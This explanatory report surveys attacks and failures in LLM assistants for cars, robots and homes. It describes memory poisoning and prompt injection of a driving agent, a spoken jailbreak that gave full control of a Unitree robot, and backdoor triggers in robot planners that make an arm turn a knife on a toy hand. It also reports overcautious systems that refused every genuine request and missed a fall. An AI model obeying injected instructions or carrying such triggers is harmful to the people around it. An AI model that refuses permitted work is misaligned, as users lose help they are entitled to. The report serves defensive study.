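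Researchers added one false note to the first agent's memory, claiming that a minor fault made it unwise to drive faster than about 45 km/h. Across eight driving situations, the target speeds fell from 80–90 km/h to 30–60 km/h, even when the driver was in a hurry. The safety check approved every target speed, because a speed such as 40 km/h broke none of its rules.

In a second experiment, the false information was a message from roadside equipment about a lower speed limit. One target speed on a fast road dropped from about 90 km/h to 36, and one on a residential street dropped from 45 to 9. The safety check again detected no problem.

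A language model produced these numbers as instructions, and no car drove at those speeds. Still, the safety check's approval is troubling, because a car doing 36 km/h among others doing 90 is a hazard even if it stays within every limit on its own motion. A check can compare an action with physical limits without testing whether the driver wanted it.

The researchers placed the false note in memory themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how an attacker would get it there. Prompt injection may be one way. Nassi and colleagues point out that the security researcher Johann Rehberger had already used it to plant entries in the saved information of another assistant, Gemini.

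Eslami and Yu recommend recording which memories, sensor readings and tools influenced each driving decision, though they did not build this. Such a record would help more in their first experiment, where it could show that the note about a fault came from neither the driver nor the car's own diagnostics. In the second, it would correctly list the roadside equipment as the source of the speed limit, but the limit would still be wrong.

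### A robot that took orders from a stranger

In late 2025 several outlets reported that researchers from the security company DARKNAVY had taken over a humanoid robot by talking to it. The robot was made by Unitree, one of the largest makers of such robots. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that the demonstration took place at GEEKCon, a hacking competition in Shanghai, and describes attackers taking full control through voice commands or wireless links. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands*, quoting Interesting Engineering, adds that the hijacked robot spread the attack by short-range radio to a second robot that was not connected to the network.

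The best evidence is Qu's *Skynet Starter Kit*, the team's own summary of a talk it gave that December at a hackers' congress in Hamburg. It says a single spoken or typed sentence was enough to get past the restrictions on the robot's LLM agent and run commands with full control of its computer. Together with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, this gave the researchers a route to any Unitree robot connected to the internet. heise's report on the talk, *39C3*, says the robot used ChatGPT's model to turn speech into actions.

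*Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes another widely repeated scene, in which Shipei Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in about a minute and it then rushed at a reporter, swinging its fist. Speech may not have been the method, since the article doesn't mention it and the team had also found ways to break in by radio.

The attacker spoke to the robot directly rather than hiding instructions in a document or under another voice, so the failure also lies in letting a stranger give orders at all. He could take over the robot because its language model had access to the operating system. An agent that makes a robot walk, wave or pick something up doesn't need access to every file and program on the machine. Without that access, the same sentence might have caused only an unwanted movement, such as a wave.

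### Looking for suspicious content

Some defences check incoming text or sound and try to stop harmful instructions before the assistant acts on them. Google's classifier does this for text. For sound, Liu and colleagues built a filter that separates a recording into two voices, checks whether they belong to the same person, and transcribes the fainter one. If the fainter voice belongs to someone else and contains meaningful words, the filter blocks the request. It needs no stored voice profile, so it would work for a guest as well as for Ruth.

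The filter reduced every kind of attack, averaged over the models, but by very different amounts.

| Disguise | Attacks that succeeded without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| High-frequency sound | 71% | 2% |
| Ultrasound that becomes speech in the microphone | 82% | 34% |
| Foreign language | 72% | 29% |
| Dialect | 56% | 19% |
| Speeded-up speech | 42% | 20% |

On the one model where the researchers compared the methods, written warnings to ignore other voices stopped some attacks, but fewer than the filter did.

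The filter also blocks some harmless requests. When the researchers mixed 200 of them with recorded background noise from each of several places, the filter wrongly blocked none in a station, one in street traffic, 28 in a cafeteria, and 70 (35%) in a small meeting room where several people were talking. A family kitchen at dinner time is probably closer to the meeting room than to the station. The filter would also miss an attacker who replays or clones the user's own voice, since it looks for a second speaker. And a 29% chance does little to deter an attacker who can try again.

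Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, asked more broadly whether an assistant with cameras and microphones can tell a real request from everything else that happens in a home. They acted out and filmed 17 short scenes in which an assistant had to decide whether to operate a device. In 14 scenes it should not act, for example because the words came from a television, a screen or two people chatting. In the other three it should act, including one in which a person had really fallen.

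Conventional detectors, such as wake-word software and programs that recognise a falling body, would have acted in all 17 scenes. The researchers inferred this from how such detectors work and did not run them. The language-model systems mostly did not act. Eight of the nine set-ups carried out none of the three genuine requests, and the ninth carried out one. All nine missed the fall.

These systems look good on an ordinary accuracy score because even a program that always refuses is right in 14 of the 17 scenes, or 82%. The most accurate set-up in the study got that score by refusing everything. Adding a transcript of the speech to one video system made it less safe, and it acted in four of the 14 scenes where it should have done nothing. Another system, which could hear the audio, kept asking the user what to do, and it changed its decision in 16 of the 17 scenes when the researchers repeated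 the test.

*PromptShield Home* is a pilot with very few scenes, only three of which involved a command on a screen or in a broadcast. It is more useful as a warning about how to measure such defences than as a ranking of them. The researchers calculate that a system that always chose correctly between detectors and one of the video models could get 16 scenes right, but they have not built one. The video model needed about 60 gigabytes of memory on a data-centre processor, so it couldn't run in a home speaker.

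Defences of this kind can stop only the attacks they recognise. They can still be useful, particularly against crude or mass-produced attacks, but a determined attacker will look for attacks they miss.

### Limiting what the assistant may do after reading

The alternative is to assume that some injected instructions will get through and to limit what they can do. Nassi and colleagues propose a simple rule: once an assistant has read outside material, it may not start another agent unless the user confirms. This would block the calendar invitation attack however it was worded, as long as the restriction lasted into the next reply. If the restriction ended with the request, the delayed version would still work.

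The researchers also suggest running a request twice, once with the outside material and once without it. If Ruth asks about her week and the two runs lead to different actions, the assistant stops and asks her. This would roughly double the computation and probably add a delay. It would also interrupt her whenever the outside material was supposed to change the action, as with the landlord's email about the heating.

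CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in 2025, follows the material in more detail. Suppose Ruth says, "If Sam's message says he's cold, turn the heating up to 21." The steps would be roughly these:

1. One language model sees only Ruth's words. It writes a short program that fetches Sam's message, finds out whether he is cold, and if so sets the heating to 21.
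2. A second model reads the message and answers that question. It has no access to any device.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and labels every value with its source. Before each action, it compares the labels with written rules about which sources may influence which actions.

If the message also contains an order to open a window, the order has no effect, because the first model never receives it and the program has no step that opens a window. This protection works even if nobody recognises the order as an attack.

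CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, with its security guarantees in force. An unprotected system completed 84%. The loss is modest, but it could be larger or smaller in a home because AgentDojo has no locks, heaters or cars. Household requests are usually short, which should make them easier to plan in advance.

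A false message saying that Sam is cold will still turn the heating up, because Ruth asked for the heating to go up if he was cold. The attacker can change an answer within her plan but cannot add a step to it. An attacker can also make a summary misleading, which matters if Ruth then acts on it herself. A rule on sources could stop some of these attacks, for example by accepting a message about Sam only if it came from his account.

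Open-ended requests are the hardest to fit into a design where the assistant writes its program before reading any outside text. If Ruth asks the assistant to do whatever the landlord's email says, it can't list the steps until it has read the email. It then has to refuse, ask her about each step or relax the rules. It would be reasonable to relax them for switching on a lamp and to refuse to unlock a door.

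Stored memories also need labels showing where they came from. If an assistant reads a preference in an email and saves it without a label, the note will later look like something the user said. The label has to stay with the note and with anything the assistant infers from it. In a home with several members, the label also has to name the person, since "the user" could be Ruth or eight-year-old Jack.

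### When the model itself is compromised

All of these defences assume that nobody has tampered with the language model itself, even if it is easily misled. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) at Binghamton University in New York State planted hidden triggers in a household robot's planning software, so that a particular word in a request would make it produce a harmful plan instead of the normal one.

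Robot makers often use a large general model on a central server and adapt it to their robot by training a small extra set of parameters, which works like a permanent preface to every request. The attack changes only these extra parameters, so inspecting the large model would not reveal it. An attacker could supply the training examples or have access to the training itself. In the main experiments, about a tenth of the examples were poisoned.

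In tests of seven models, the triggers produced the harmful plan 97% to 100% of the time. Without a trigger, the models almost never behaved badly. In a simulated home, five of the altered planners did slightly better on average than planners without the attack at six ordinary tasks, such as reading a book or turning on a light. A buyer who tried out the robot would therefore have found nothing wrong.

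Planting many triggers at once makes the attack harder to find, because most methods for detecting such tampering look for a single one. With 20 carefully chosen triggers, even the least effective worked 98% of the time, and an ordinary word set off the harmful plan in at most 1.6% of cases. The team also ran a plan on a real robot arm in a laboratory. When a request to serve an apple contained a trigger, the robot put the apple on a board, picked up a toy knife and turned the knife on a toy hand.

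Tracking where instructions came from helps with part of this. If the trigger word arrives in an email or an invitation, a design like CaMeL keeps it away from the model that writes the plan, and nothing happens. Tracking doesn't help if the attacker says the word to the robot or tricks the owner into saying it, because the record correctly shows a spoken request from a person in the room. The order to cut the hand came from the model's parameters, which a record of the conversation doesn't cover.

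A different kind of provenance record would help here, one that shows who trained the parameters, on which examples, and whether anyone has altered them since. This matters because many robotics companies don't train their own models and may use one from a third party, as Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users* (Van Wonderen, 2026). The record would reveal a swapped file, but not poisoned examples that a trusted supplier had bought unknowingly.

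*MuTRAP* does not test a defence. The same group has since built PROTEA, which uses an LLM to check whether each step of a plan serves the stated goal, while tracking how the surroundings change. If the goal is to slice an apple, the check should allow picking up a knife but not moving it to a hand. Van Wonderen gives no success rates for PROTEA. If the checker and planner share a supplier or training data, the same attacker may have compromised both. A rule in the arm's controller that stops the blade when a hand is near would not depend on either model.

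## Requests the assistant misunderstands

An assistant can do the wrong thing even when nobody is attacking it. Misinterpretation occurs when an assistant misunderstands a genuine request from someone entitled to make it. Speech recognition may get the words wrong, or the assistant may pick the wrong device or action even when the words are right.

Misunderstood requests are a matter for security design as well as quality control, because an assistant can take the wrong action even when every identity check passes. Suppose Ruth asks the assistant to turn off the hall light and it unlocks the front door instead. A live person spoke, the voice and account were hers, and no stranger's text influenced the request, but a burglar who tries the door that night can still get in.

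### A reading light on an unlit highway

The clearest case is the crash of a Lynk & Co Z20, a compact electric SUV from a brand owned by the Chinese carmaker Geely, on the night of 25 February 2026. The driver was on a highway without street lamps when he asked the car's voice assistant to turn off the reading light. Every interior and exterior light went out, including the headlights. He could not turn them back on by voice, and the car hit the guardrail. Internet Info Agency (2026), a Chinese news service, reported that nobody was hurt.

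Mu Jun, deputy general manager of Lynk & Co's sales company, apologised on the social network Weibo the next evening. According to Gasgoo's *Voice command mistakenly switches off headlights during night driving* (2026), he confirmed that a voice command had mistakenly switched off the headlights of a moving Z20. He said the company had already sent owners an over-the-air software update, and that drivers could now turn off a moving car's headlights only by hand.

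A dashcam also recorded the crash, according to Ismail (2026) in *Driver Crashes After Unintentionally Disabling Headlights With a Voice Command*. The footage and the apology make this case much better documented than most stories about misbehaving cars. However, the claim that the darkness caused the crash comes from the driver, and reports differ on what the car did when he asked for the lights again. InsideEVs' *A Software Glitched Turned Off The Lights, Then The Car Crashed* reports that the assistant replied that it could not complete the operation, whereas Internet Info Agency reports that the assistant did not respond to several attempts to wake it.

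The exact request is also uncertain. In Internet Info Agency's later account, the driver asked the system to turn off "all reading lights" and it took this to mean all the vehicle's lights. The two requests are similar enough that this would explain the error. Unlike the other reports, Gasgoo's *When Voice Can Turn Off Headlights, Who Controls Safety?* (2026) says that a passenger gave the command.

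### What other cars did

Within a day, owners of other makes were trying the same thing. Internet Info Agency's comparison of makes gives these results:

| Make | Asked by voice to turn off the lights | What customer service said |
|---|---|---|
| Zeekr (also owned by Geely) | A broad request for all lights worked while driving | Normally possible only in Park |
| Deepal S05 | A broad request turned off the outside lights at once | What the car actually does takes precedence |
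| Tesla | The car told the driver to park first | No reply reported |
| Xiaomi | Worked only in Park | No reply reported |
| XPeng | Worked only through a shortcut that the owner had set up | Low beams must be turned off by hand |

These were informal tests by owners, so they are weak evidence of how common the flaw was. According to Ismail, most cars blocked a specific request to turn off the headlights, but on some models a vaguer request to turn off all the lights worked. Zeekr's customer service described a rule that its cars evidently didn't apply to every request. This suggests that the makers had attached the safeguard to certain phrases instead of to the headlights. A list of forbidden phrases is a poor safeguard for an assistant marketed as understanding requests however people phrase them.

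Lynk & Co could have known about the flaw. Owners told Gasgoo that they had noticed it long before the crash, and some owners of the brand's other models found that their cars would not turn off the lights by voice while in Drive.

### Three failures and one fix

The crash happened only because the assistant misunderstood the request, nothing stopped it from turning off the headlights at speed, and the driver had no quick way to turn them back on.

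Interpreting the words correctly would have prevented this crash, but it is the hardest of the three to guarantee. For example, if 100,000 cars each received five requests about lights a day, and the assistant took one request in 100,000 to mean every light on the car, five cars a day would lose their headlights. Zhang Xiang, secretary-general of the International Intelligent Vehicle Engineering Association, expects voice recognition to take five to ten years or longer to mature, according to Global Times' *Lynk & Co moves swiftly to fix voice-controlled lighting issue* (2026).

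A quick way to turn the lights back on might have saved the car. One seems to have existed, since Gasgoo quotes owners who knew that holding the high-beam lever would force the lights on until they could restart the system. But the driver would have had to know this trick, which circulates among experienced owners, and remember it in the dark at highway speed. Trying to turn the lights on by voice only used up his time. By his account, the car failed to carry out that order, although it had accepted the earlier spoken order that put it in danger.

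Only an interlock would have prevented the crash whatever the assistant heard. An interlock is a fixed rule in the device that blocks an action in a given physical state, whoever asks. If the lights cannot be turned off by voice while the car is moving, a misunderstood request only briefly delays and irritates the driver. Lynk & Co chose this fix and had it ready within about a day, so it was probably missing before because nobody had thought of the case. The same rule also blocks requests that come from a hidden voice, a planted instruction or a child.

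An interlock covers only the dangers that engineers have listed. It does nothing if the headlights fail for some other reason, such as a software crash, so the driver still needs a switch.

### The argument in China, and the rules on buttons

Chinese carmakers have been moving controls from buttons to touchscreens and voice, partly for looks and partly because it is cheaper. Caixin Global's *Smart Car That Mistakenly Turned Off Headlights Sparks Safety Debate* (2026) reported that experts called for physical back-ups for safety controls after the crash. Some owners told Global Times that the quick repair had reassured them, while others said that the flaw should never have occurred. Zhang Xiang called the flaw a stage in the development of intelligent cars and not a failure of product quality, but he also wanted clearer national standards.

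The lawyer Lei Wen told Gasgoo that an owner could sue both the maker and the seller if the accidental lights-off command and the lack of a physical emergency control counted as a defect. A clear manual might reduce the maker's liability. According to an AI-generated digest on Caixin Global's page, Lynk & Co did not formally recall the cars, and some experts thought it should have for the sake of transparency.

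The same digest dates the industry ministry's first draft rule on physical controls to 12 February, thirteen days before the crash. By December 2026, three separate measures were under way, and they are easy to confuse.

- **The standard on controls, GB 4094.** The draft requires dedicated physical controls for 19 functions, with a planned start on 1 July 2027. Electrek's *China is bringing buttons back to cars, ending trend led by Tesla* (2026) called it final in July, but Internet Info Agency's *MIIT Proposes Mandatory Physical Buttons for 19 Driving Functions, Effective July 2027* (2026) described it in August as a draft open for comment. Roepel (2026), in *China Is Ditching Touchscreens For Essential Controls In New Cars*, still called the rules drafted in mid-September.
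- **The general safety standard, GB 7258-2026.** This one is final. 段 (2026), in *明年7月实施！《机动车运行安全技术条件》强制性国标发布*, reported its approval on 31 August. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and includes requirements for virtual controls, meaning touch-sensitive and similar substitutes for buttons.
- **The notice on innovative designs.** Four ministries published this draft on 10 October. Global Times' *China proposes tougher vehicle designing, testing rules* (2026) says that it would apply to makers seeking approval for new models from 1 January 2027, and that makers of models already approved would have to file extra test data by 1 July.

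The October notice comes closest to addressing the Z20's problem. According to the financial news site JRJ (2026), it lists lights, wipers and defrosting as functions critical to driving safety, and requires any car that runs them through virtual controls to have physical ones as well. AsiaOne's *China proposes stricter car design, testing rules* (2026) reports that the ministry acted because some makers had rushed out models without enough validation. It is less clear whether the 19 functions in GB 4094 include headlights. Electrek names ten of them, including turn signals, the horn and wipers but not headlights, while Roepel includes lighting.

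AutoBuzz's *China says enough with touchscreens, mandates physical buttons from 2027* lists GB 4094's requirements for a proper control, which are an operating area of at least 10 by 10 millimetres, a fixed position, feedback the driver can feel or hear, and basic functions that keep working if the car's main system crashes or loses power. New models would have 13 months after the start date to comply and existing models 19, so manufacturers could still build cars without these buttons until early 2029.

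A physical control is faster as well as more reliable. Internet Info Agency cites simulations by Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, in which drivers took an average of 1.2 seconds to switch on the hazard lights with a button and 4.7 seconds with a touchscreen. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 33 metres in 1.2 seconds and 130 metres in 4.7 seconds. Since January 2026, Euro NCAP has also required physical controls for a five-star rating, AutoBuzz reports.

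But as the press describes them, these rules all concern what a car must have, and none forbids an assistant from turning off the headlights. A car with a good light switch and the Z20's old software could comply. The rules would fix the third failure, the lack of a way to undo the mistake, but leave the second to the carmaker. The October draft also requires testing of new forms of interaction between people and cars, which may include voice.

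Bai Haotian (2026), a commentator at the Beijing News, thinks that speed, recognition and access to functions remain problems for voice control, so it can't replace buttons. He also warns against makers fitting cheap, badly placed buttons just to satisfy the rule.

### Testing assistants on vague and impossible requests

CAR-bench (Kirmayr, Stappen and Andre, 2026) measures how well LLM agents handle unclear requests in a car. An LLM plays a driver with a hidden goal and exchanges text messages with the agent, which can use 58 software tools and must follow 19 rules (*TRACE*, 2026). Some tasks are ordinary requests. In others, the designers have removed a tool, setting or result that the agent needs, and the agent should admit that it can't do the job. The rest are deliberately ambiguous, and the agent should resolve the ambiguity itself where it can and ask the driver only where it must.

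According to *Policy as Code* (2026), the main score counts a task only if the agent succeeds in all three independent attempts. This strict standard is right for a car because drivers come to rely on a command that has worked before.

*From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (Bouchekir, Safin and Momcilovic, 2026) describes a competition entry in which Claude Opus 4.8, a model from Anthropic, drafts each response and a separate program checks it before the system acts. The entry placed between ninth and eleventh of 21, so it is a fair example of a capable system. The organisers tested it on 30 unpublished tasks, ten of each kind.

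| Kind of task | Succeeded in a single try | Succeeded in all three tries | Succeeded at least once in three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Missing capability | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Ambiguous request | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| All 30 tasks | 66.7% | 53.3% | 80% |

Each row of the table covers only ten tasks, so one task moves a score by ten points and the ranking of the three kinds is shaky. The evidence of inconsistency is stronger, as eight of the 30 tasks succeeded on some tries and failed on others, although the tasks hadn't changed. Without the checker, the organisers' plain system completed 50% of the tasks on all three tries, so the checker added the equivalent of one task. The checker mostly helped the system succeed at least once (80% of tasks, against 66.7% without it).

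Missing capabilities are easier to catch because software can check which devices and commands exist. The checker rejects any device identifier that no earlier search returned, and it compares what the agent says it has done with what it actually did. If the agent says it has closed all the windows but no command for that exists, the checker sends the reply back for correction. The same check would be valuable at home. If an assistant tells Ruth it has locked the front door when the lock is offline, she is less safe than if it had done nothing, because she won't go and look.

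When a request is ambiguous, a program can verify that the agent asked a question and got an answer, but not whether it should have asked. Bouchekir and colleagues left that judgement to a second LLM, which sometimes got it wrong. With their checks, each turn took 19.2 seconds instead of 3.2, and a car travelling at 100 km/h covers more than 500 metres in that time.

CAR-bench uses typed messages and a simulated car, so it leaves out engine noise, accents and speech recognition. Error rates in real cars could be higher for that reason, or lower if drivers mostly ask for simple things.

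### Mistakes at home

An assistant in a home can misunderstand people who were not talking to it. In an accidental activation, it mistakes ordinary sound for its wake word and treats whatever follows as a request. It operates a device only if it also mistakes what it hears next for a command.

LLM assistants act on looser remarks than older assistants did, so a false wake is now more likely to have an effect. If a smart speaker wakes by mistake once a day and acts on one in 50 of the remarks it hears, the household gets about seven unwanted actions a year. If it acts on one in 1,000, the household gets one about every three years. An LLM can also recognise that a sentence was part of a conversation between two people, but the systems tested for *PromptShield Home* were too cautious about this.

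There is little evidence about ordinary errors since Google and Amazon switched their assistants to LLMs. *Google rolls out an update that finally tightens the screws on Gemini* (Diaz, 2026) reported in late October that Gemini for Home had been struggling and that Google was releasing a large smart-home patch. This is a journalist's impression of one product and gives no error rate. Neither company seems to publish how often its assistant operates the wrong device, although both could estimate this from how often people reverse a command within a few seconds. Mistakes may also have become more frequent simply because customers who upgrade use their smart homes more, as Amazon reports.

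### When to ask and when to guess

A clarifying question, such as "The reading light or the ceiling light?", asks which of several things the user meant, whereas a confirmation asks about one action the assistant has already chosen.

Asking is better than guessing when

(1 − p) × H > Q

where p is the probability that the assistant's best reading is right, H is the harm of acting on a wrong one, and Q is the cost of the question in time and attention. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure which lamp Ruth means, a wrong guess takes her five seconds to correct, and a question takes four. Guessing costs half a second on average, so the assistant should guess. Now suppose that it is 99% sure she wants the boiler off for the weekend, and that a mistake in January would cost her £500. The remaining doubt is worth £5, and a four-second question is cheap.

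The assistant can often improve its chance of understanding a request correctly without asking the user. If only one reading light is on, a request to turn off the reading light has only one sensible target. If a request could still be read narrowly or broadly, the narrow reading is usually the better guess. If the Z20 had turned off one lamp when the driver wanted several off, he could have asked again.

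The weak point of the formula is p, because an assistant has to notice that it is unsure. Nothing in the reports suggests that the Z20's software detected any uncertainty. If p is wrongly close to 1, the assistant will never ask, however large H is. The most harmful actions should therefore trigger a check regardless of p. For headlights, though, a question would be a bad safeguard, because it would take a driver's attention at night for a request that almost nobody makes on purpose.

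Too many questions from the assistant also do harm, because a household that has to answer several a day will start answering without listening.

### Getting back to where things were

Even an assistant that interprets requests well will sometimes do the wrong thing, and the user then needs to reverse it. Gemini for Home lets users correct a command midway, but this helps only if they catch the mistake before the assistant acts.

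The Z20 incident shows that recovery shouldn't depend on the component that made the mistake. The driver's natural response was to speak again to the assistant that had just failed him. A wall switch, a dial on the thermostat or a key in the door works even if the software misunderstands a request or the internet connection is down. A household that replaces its last wall switch with a smart bulb and a speaker has given up this fallback, perhaps without noticing.

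When a user asks the assistant to reverse a change, it should restore the earlier state, so the software has to record that state before each change. If Ruth says "undo that" after the heating has dropped from 20 degrees to 12, it should go back to 20 without her having to remember the number. For a car or a lock, returning to the safer state should also be easier than leaving it, so turning headlights on or locking a door should never take more steps than the reverse.

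When an assistant is activated by accident, the user may not know there is anything to undo. For example, a television in an empty room may cause the assistant to turn the boiler off. No one is there to hear a spoken reply, so the assistant would have to send a message to the user's phone. It would have to limit these messages to important changes, such as those to heating, locks and alarms, or the user would stop reading them.

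## Who may do what, and what enforces it

Authorization is the decision about whether an assistant should carry out a request, even one it understands perfectly. It depends on who is asking, the action, the state of the device, and the source of the request, such as a voice in the room, a signed-in phone or text in an email.

Take the request "Unlock all doors", spoken in a car. The table gives reasonable answers.

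| Who asks | Car parked | Car at motorway speed |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | Unlock | Refuse |
| Adult passenger | Ask for confirmation | Refuse |
| Child | Refuse, or ask the driver | Refuse |
| A voice that may be a recording | Refuse | Refuse |

The passenger's row follows Afroze and colleagues, who also say a car should allow unlocking when parked and refuse it at highway speed. The answers for the child and the possible recording are judgements, and a parent with a sensible 14-year-old might choose differently.

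Rules about the state of a device are easier to enforce than rules about people, because speaker recognition makes mistakes. At motorway speed, a car should apply the same rules to everybody, so it only has to check its speed. When the car is parked, whether it should allow a command depends on who is asking, so it also has to identify the speaker.

### What households want

Many smart-home apps let a guest use either all of a device's functions or none of them. He, Golla and colleagues (2018), in *Rethinking Access Control and Authentication for the Home Internet of Things (IoT)*, asked 425 American adults what they would want instead. Each participant considered one of 22 actions, such as switching lights, ordering goods online or deleting a lock's history, and said whether a spouse, a 16-year-old, an 8-year-old, a visiting relative, a babysitter and a neighbour should each be able to do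 it always, sometimes or never.

Answers differed sharply between actions on the same device. For a voice assistant, 32.5% of answers were "never" for playing music and 59.7% for ordering goods. For a smart lock, 25.6% were "never" for answering the door (excluding the young child) and 76.8% for deleting the lock's history. He et al. conclude that permissions should attach to actions rather than devices.

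The person mattered at least as much. Averaged over all the actions, 93.5% of participants would always give a spouse access, compared with 18.1% for a visiting relative, 10.3% for a babysitter, 8.3% for the 8-year-old and 0.7% for the neighbour.

Respondents also thought permission should depend on circumstances. On average, 78.1% said the user's age should matter, and 43.6% said who else was nearby should matter. The device's current state ranked last, at 23.7%. It would probably rank much higher for cars, where the same action can be harmless or deadly depending on speed. The study included no high-wattage appliances, so it provides little evidence about what people want for heaters.

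People were bothered both by access wrongly granted and by access wrongly refused. Of those who would never give a neighbour access, 64.1% called granting it by mistake a major inconvenience. Of those who would always let somebody see whether the door was locked, 63.9% said the same of a wrong refusal, often because they feared getting locked out. Some also worried that a spouse would take a refusal as a sign of distrust.

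The 425 participants were spread over 22 actions, so only about 19 people judged each one, and they were imagining the situations. The broad pattern is credible, but the percentages for single actions are rough.

From the answers, He and colleagues derived a short set of defaults:

- Anyone at home may adjust the lights.
- Spouses may do everything except delete logs, which nobody may do.
- Young children may use devices only under supervision.
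- Visitors may use devices only while they are in the house, and may never use locks, doors or cameras.

Even this list has an exception, because two-thirds of participants would sometimes let a babysitter answer the door. The rule for visitors also requires the system to determine where the babysitter is, which is feasible. *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes* (2019) describes an app with location-based and supervised access, which seven households tried for a month.

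### What Google and Matter offer

Each person in a Google Home household is either an Admin or a Member. An Admin has full control, including adding and removing people. A Member has basic controls, and an Admin can also grant them the Settings and Activity permissions. Settings gives full control of every device and the home's automations, and Activity gives access to camera and lock history. Children's accounts are Member accounts with both permissions off.

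Each permission covers the whole home. Google describes no way to let a babysitter lock the front door but not unlock it, or watch the porch camera but not the bedroom one. Roles are assigned to accounts, but anyone in the room can talk to the speaker. Google advises homes with more than six members to set up voice recognition first for people who need specific controls, such as children and guests. The limits on those people then depend on the speaker recognising their voices.

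In Matter, the shared standard for home devices, the device itself enforces permissions. Under Matter's *Access Control Guide*, a device must check every request against a list of permissions and reject any request the list doesn't allow. Each entry in the list names a privilege level, the controllers that have it (equipment or software such as a hub, a speaker or an app), and sometimes the group of functions it covers.

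Matter's *ACL Cluster* defines the levels of permission a controller can have. View, the lowest, lets it read the device's state. Operate lets it use the device's main function, Manage lets it change lasting settings, and Administer lets it read and change the permission list. Each level includes the ones below it.

The check works without the internet and keeps out any controller that isn't on the list. Ruth's speaker can be on the list, but Ruth herself can't. If eight-year-old Jack tells the speaker to unlock the door, the lock receives the order from a controller that is allowed to operate it. Locking and unlocking belong to the same group of functions, so an entry that lets a speaker lock the door normally lets it unlock the door too. The standard guarantees room for only three entries per network, with four controllers in each, which is too few for detailed household rules.

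Matter 1.6, the newest version, dates from June 2026. Several companies' controllers can now administer one network together, and a household can add or remove an administrator without changing the devices, according to the Connectivity Standards Alliance's *Matter 1.6 Enables More Intuitive Setup, Multi-Ecosystem Experiences, and Context-Driven Control*.

Assistants can also send a thermostat a suggestion instead of an order. The thermostat compares the suggestion with the owner's preferences and recent events, decides for itself whether to follow it, and reports a reason if it declines. For example, if somebody has just turned the temperature up by hand, the thermostat can disregard a suggestion moments later to turn it down. The alliance presents this as a way to improve comfort and save energy, and direct orders presumably remain possible.

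### When the danger is a legitimate account holder

These schemes assume that the people with the widest permissions mean well. An abusive partner often has a valid account, a familiar voice and the right PIN, so identity checks correctly accept them.

Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It’s the Equivalent of Feeling Like You’re in Jail*, interviewed 17 people who support victims of partner violence and three victims. They collected 39 cases of abuse through connected devices. Spying with cameras and trackers came up most often, but some abusers used devices that an assistant can operate. One victim couldn't sleep because the lights kept flickering, and changes to the temperature raised the energy bill. One abuser changed the code on a shared smart lock and shut the victim out of the house. Another used a smart speaker to find out when the victim would be at the grocery store,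 and confronted them there. Most of the accounts are second-hand and come from the American Midwest, so they don't show how common this abuse is.

Abusers can misuse home devices without technical skill. In *Spy-oT*, Turk and Hutchings (2025) had people look for abusive uses of these devices, and participants at every level of expertise concentrated on non-technical methods. Turk and Hutchings identify access control and logging as the features that most need redesigning.

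Nearly everyone in He's study wanted spouses to have full control by default, but that default also gives full control to an abusive spouse. Google's Admin role has the same weakness because any Admin can remove another, so in a dispute whoever acts first keeps control of the home. If the person who set up the locks or thermostat leaves the Google household, the others lose access to those devices.

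Victims who try to take back control face other obstacles. One asked Amazon to detach a video doorbell from a partner who had moved out, but learned that this required the partner's password. Google notifies people when an Admin removes them, and Stephenson and colleagues found that many victims change nothing because they fear the abuser will notice and retaliate. A restraining order requires the abuser to leave the house but doesn't explicitly require them to give up the devices in it.

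The possible remedies can help either the victim or the abuser. A waiting period before one Admin can remove another would protect a victim from sudden exclusion, but it would also keep an abuser connected for days after the victim tried to remove them. A reset button inside the house returns control to whoever lives there, which helps the victim only once the abuser has left.

Logs can also either help or harm victims of abuse. A record of who turned the heating down would give victims proof they often lack, but abusers already use door and alarm logs to follow their partners' movements. A log could record who changed a setting without recording when people come and go.

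With fixed limits, nobody has to decide which partner is in the right. If a thermostat rejects any remote order to go below 15 degrees in winter, nobody can freeze the house from elsewhere, whoever owns the account.

### How well language models make the decision

In September 2026, Afroze and colleagues tested whether language models can authorize commands themselves. They wrote 202 scenarios, each with a command, the speaker's role (driver, passenger, child or unknown), the state of the car and the functions available. Each scenario also states whether the system has authenticated the speaker and whether the command might be a recording.

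The model makes one of seven decisions. It can carry out the command (the right answer in 41 scenarios), refuse (57), ask what the speaker meant (20), ask for confirmation (20), leave the driver to do it by hand (20), respond to an emergency (16), or make no tool call because the car lacks the function (28).

| Model | Agreed with the reference answer | Carried out a command wrongly (161 scenarios) | Refused a command wrongly (41 scenarios) |
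|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40.1% | 6 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 22 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 89.1% | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 88.1% | 2 | 0 |

The two Llama models are small enough to run on a modest graphics card, so a carmaker could run one in the car. The larger one agreed with the reference answers more often but wrongly carried out 22 commands, nearly four times as many as the smaller one. The smaller one looks safer partly because it refused so many commands. The differences in agreement among the other three models could be due to chance.

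The better models recognised all 16 emergencies. They did worse at deciding when to leave an action to the driver, where GPT-4o got 13 of 20 right and Gemini Flash 17. The two Gemini models each gave the reference answer in only 44 of the 57 scenarios that called for a refusal, but most of their other answers, such as asking a question, also left the car as it was.

Afroze and colleagues also tested the smallest model with three versions of its instructions. Given only the list of seven decisions, it agreed with the reference answers 29.2% of the time, refused 37 of the 41 legitimate commands and wrongly carried out three commands. Given general advice about vehicle safety, it refused all 41 legitimate commands, wrongly carried out none and scored 28.2%, the same as a program that refused everything. Given detailed rules on who may do what and when, it scored 40.1% and refused only 17 legitimate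 commands, but it wrongly carried out six commands.

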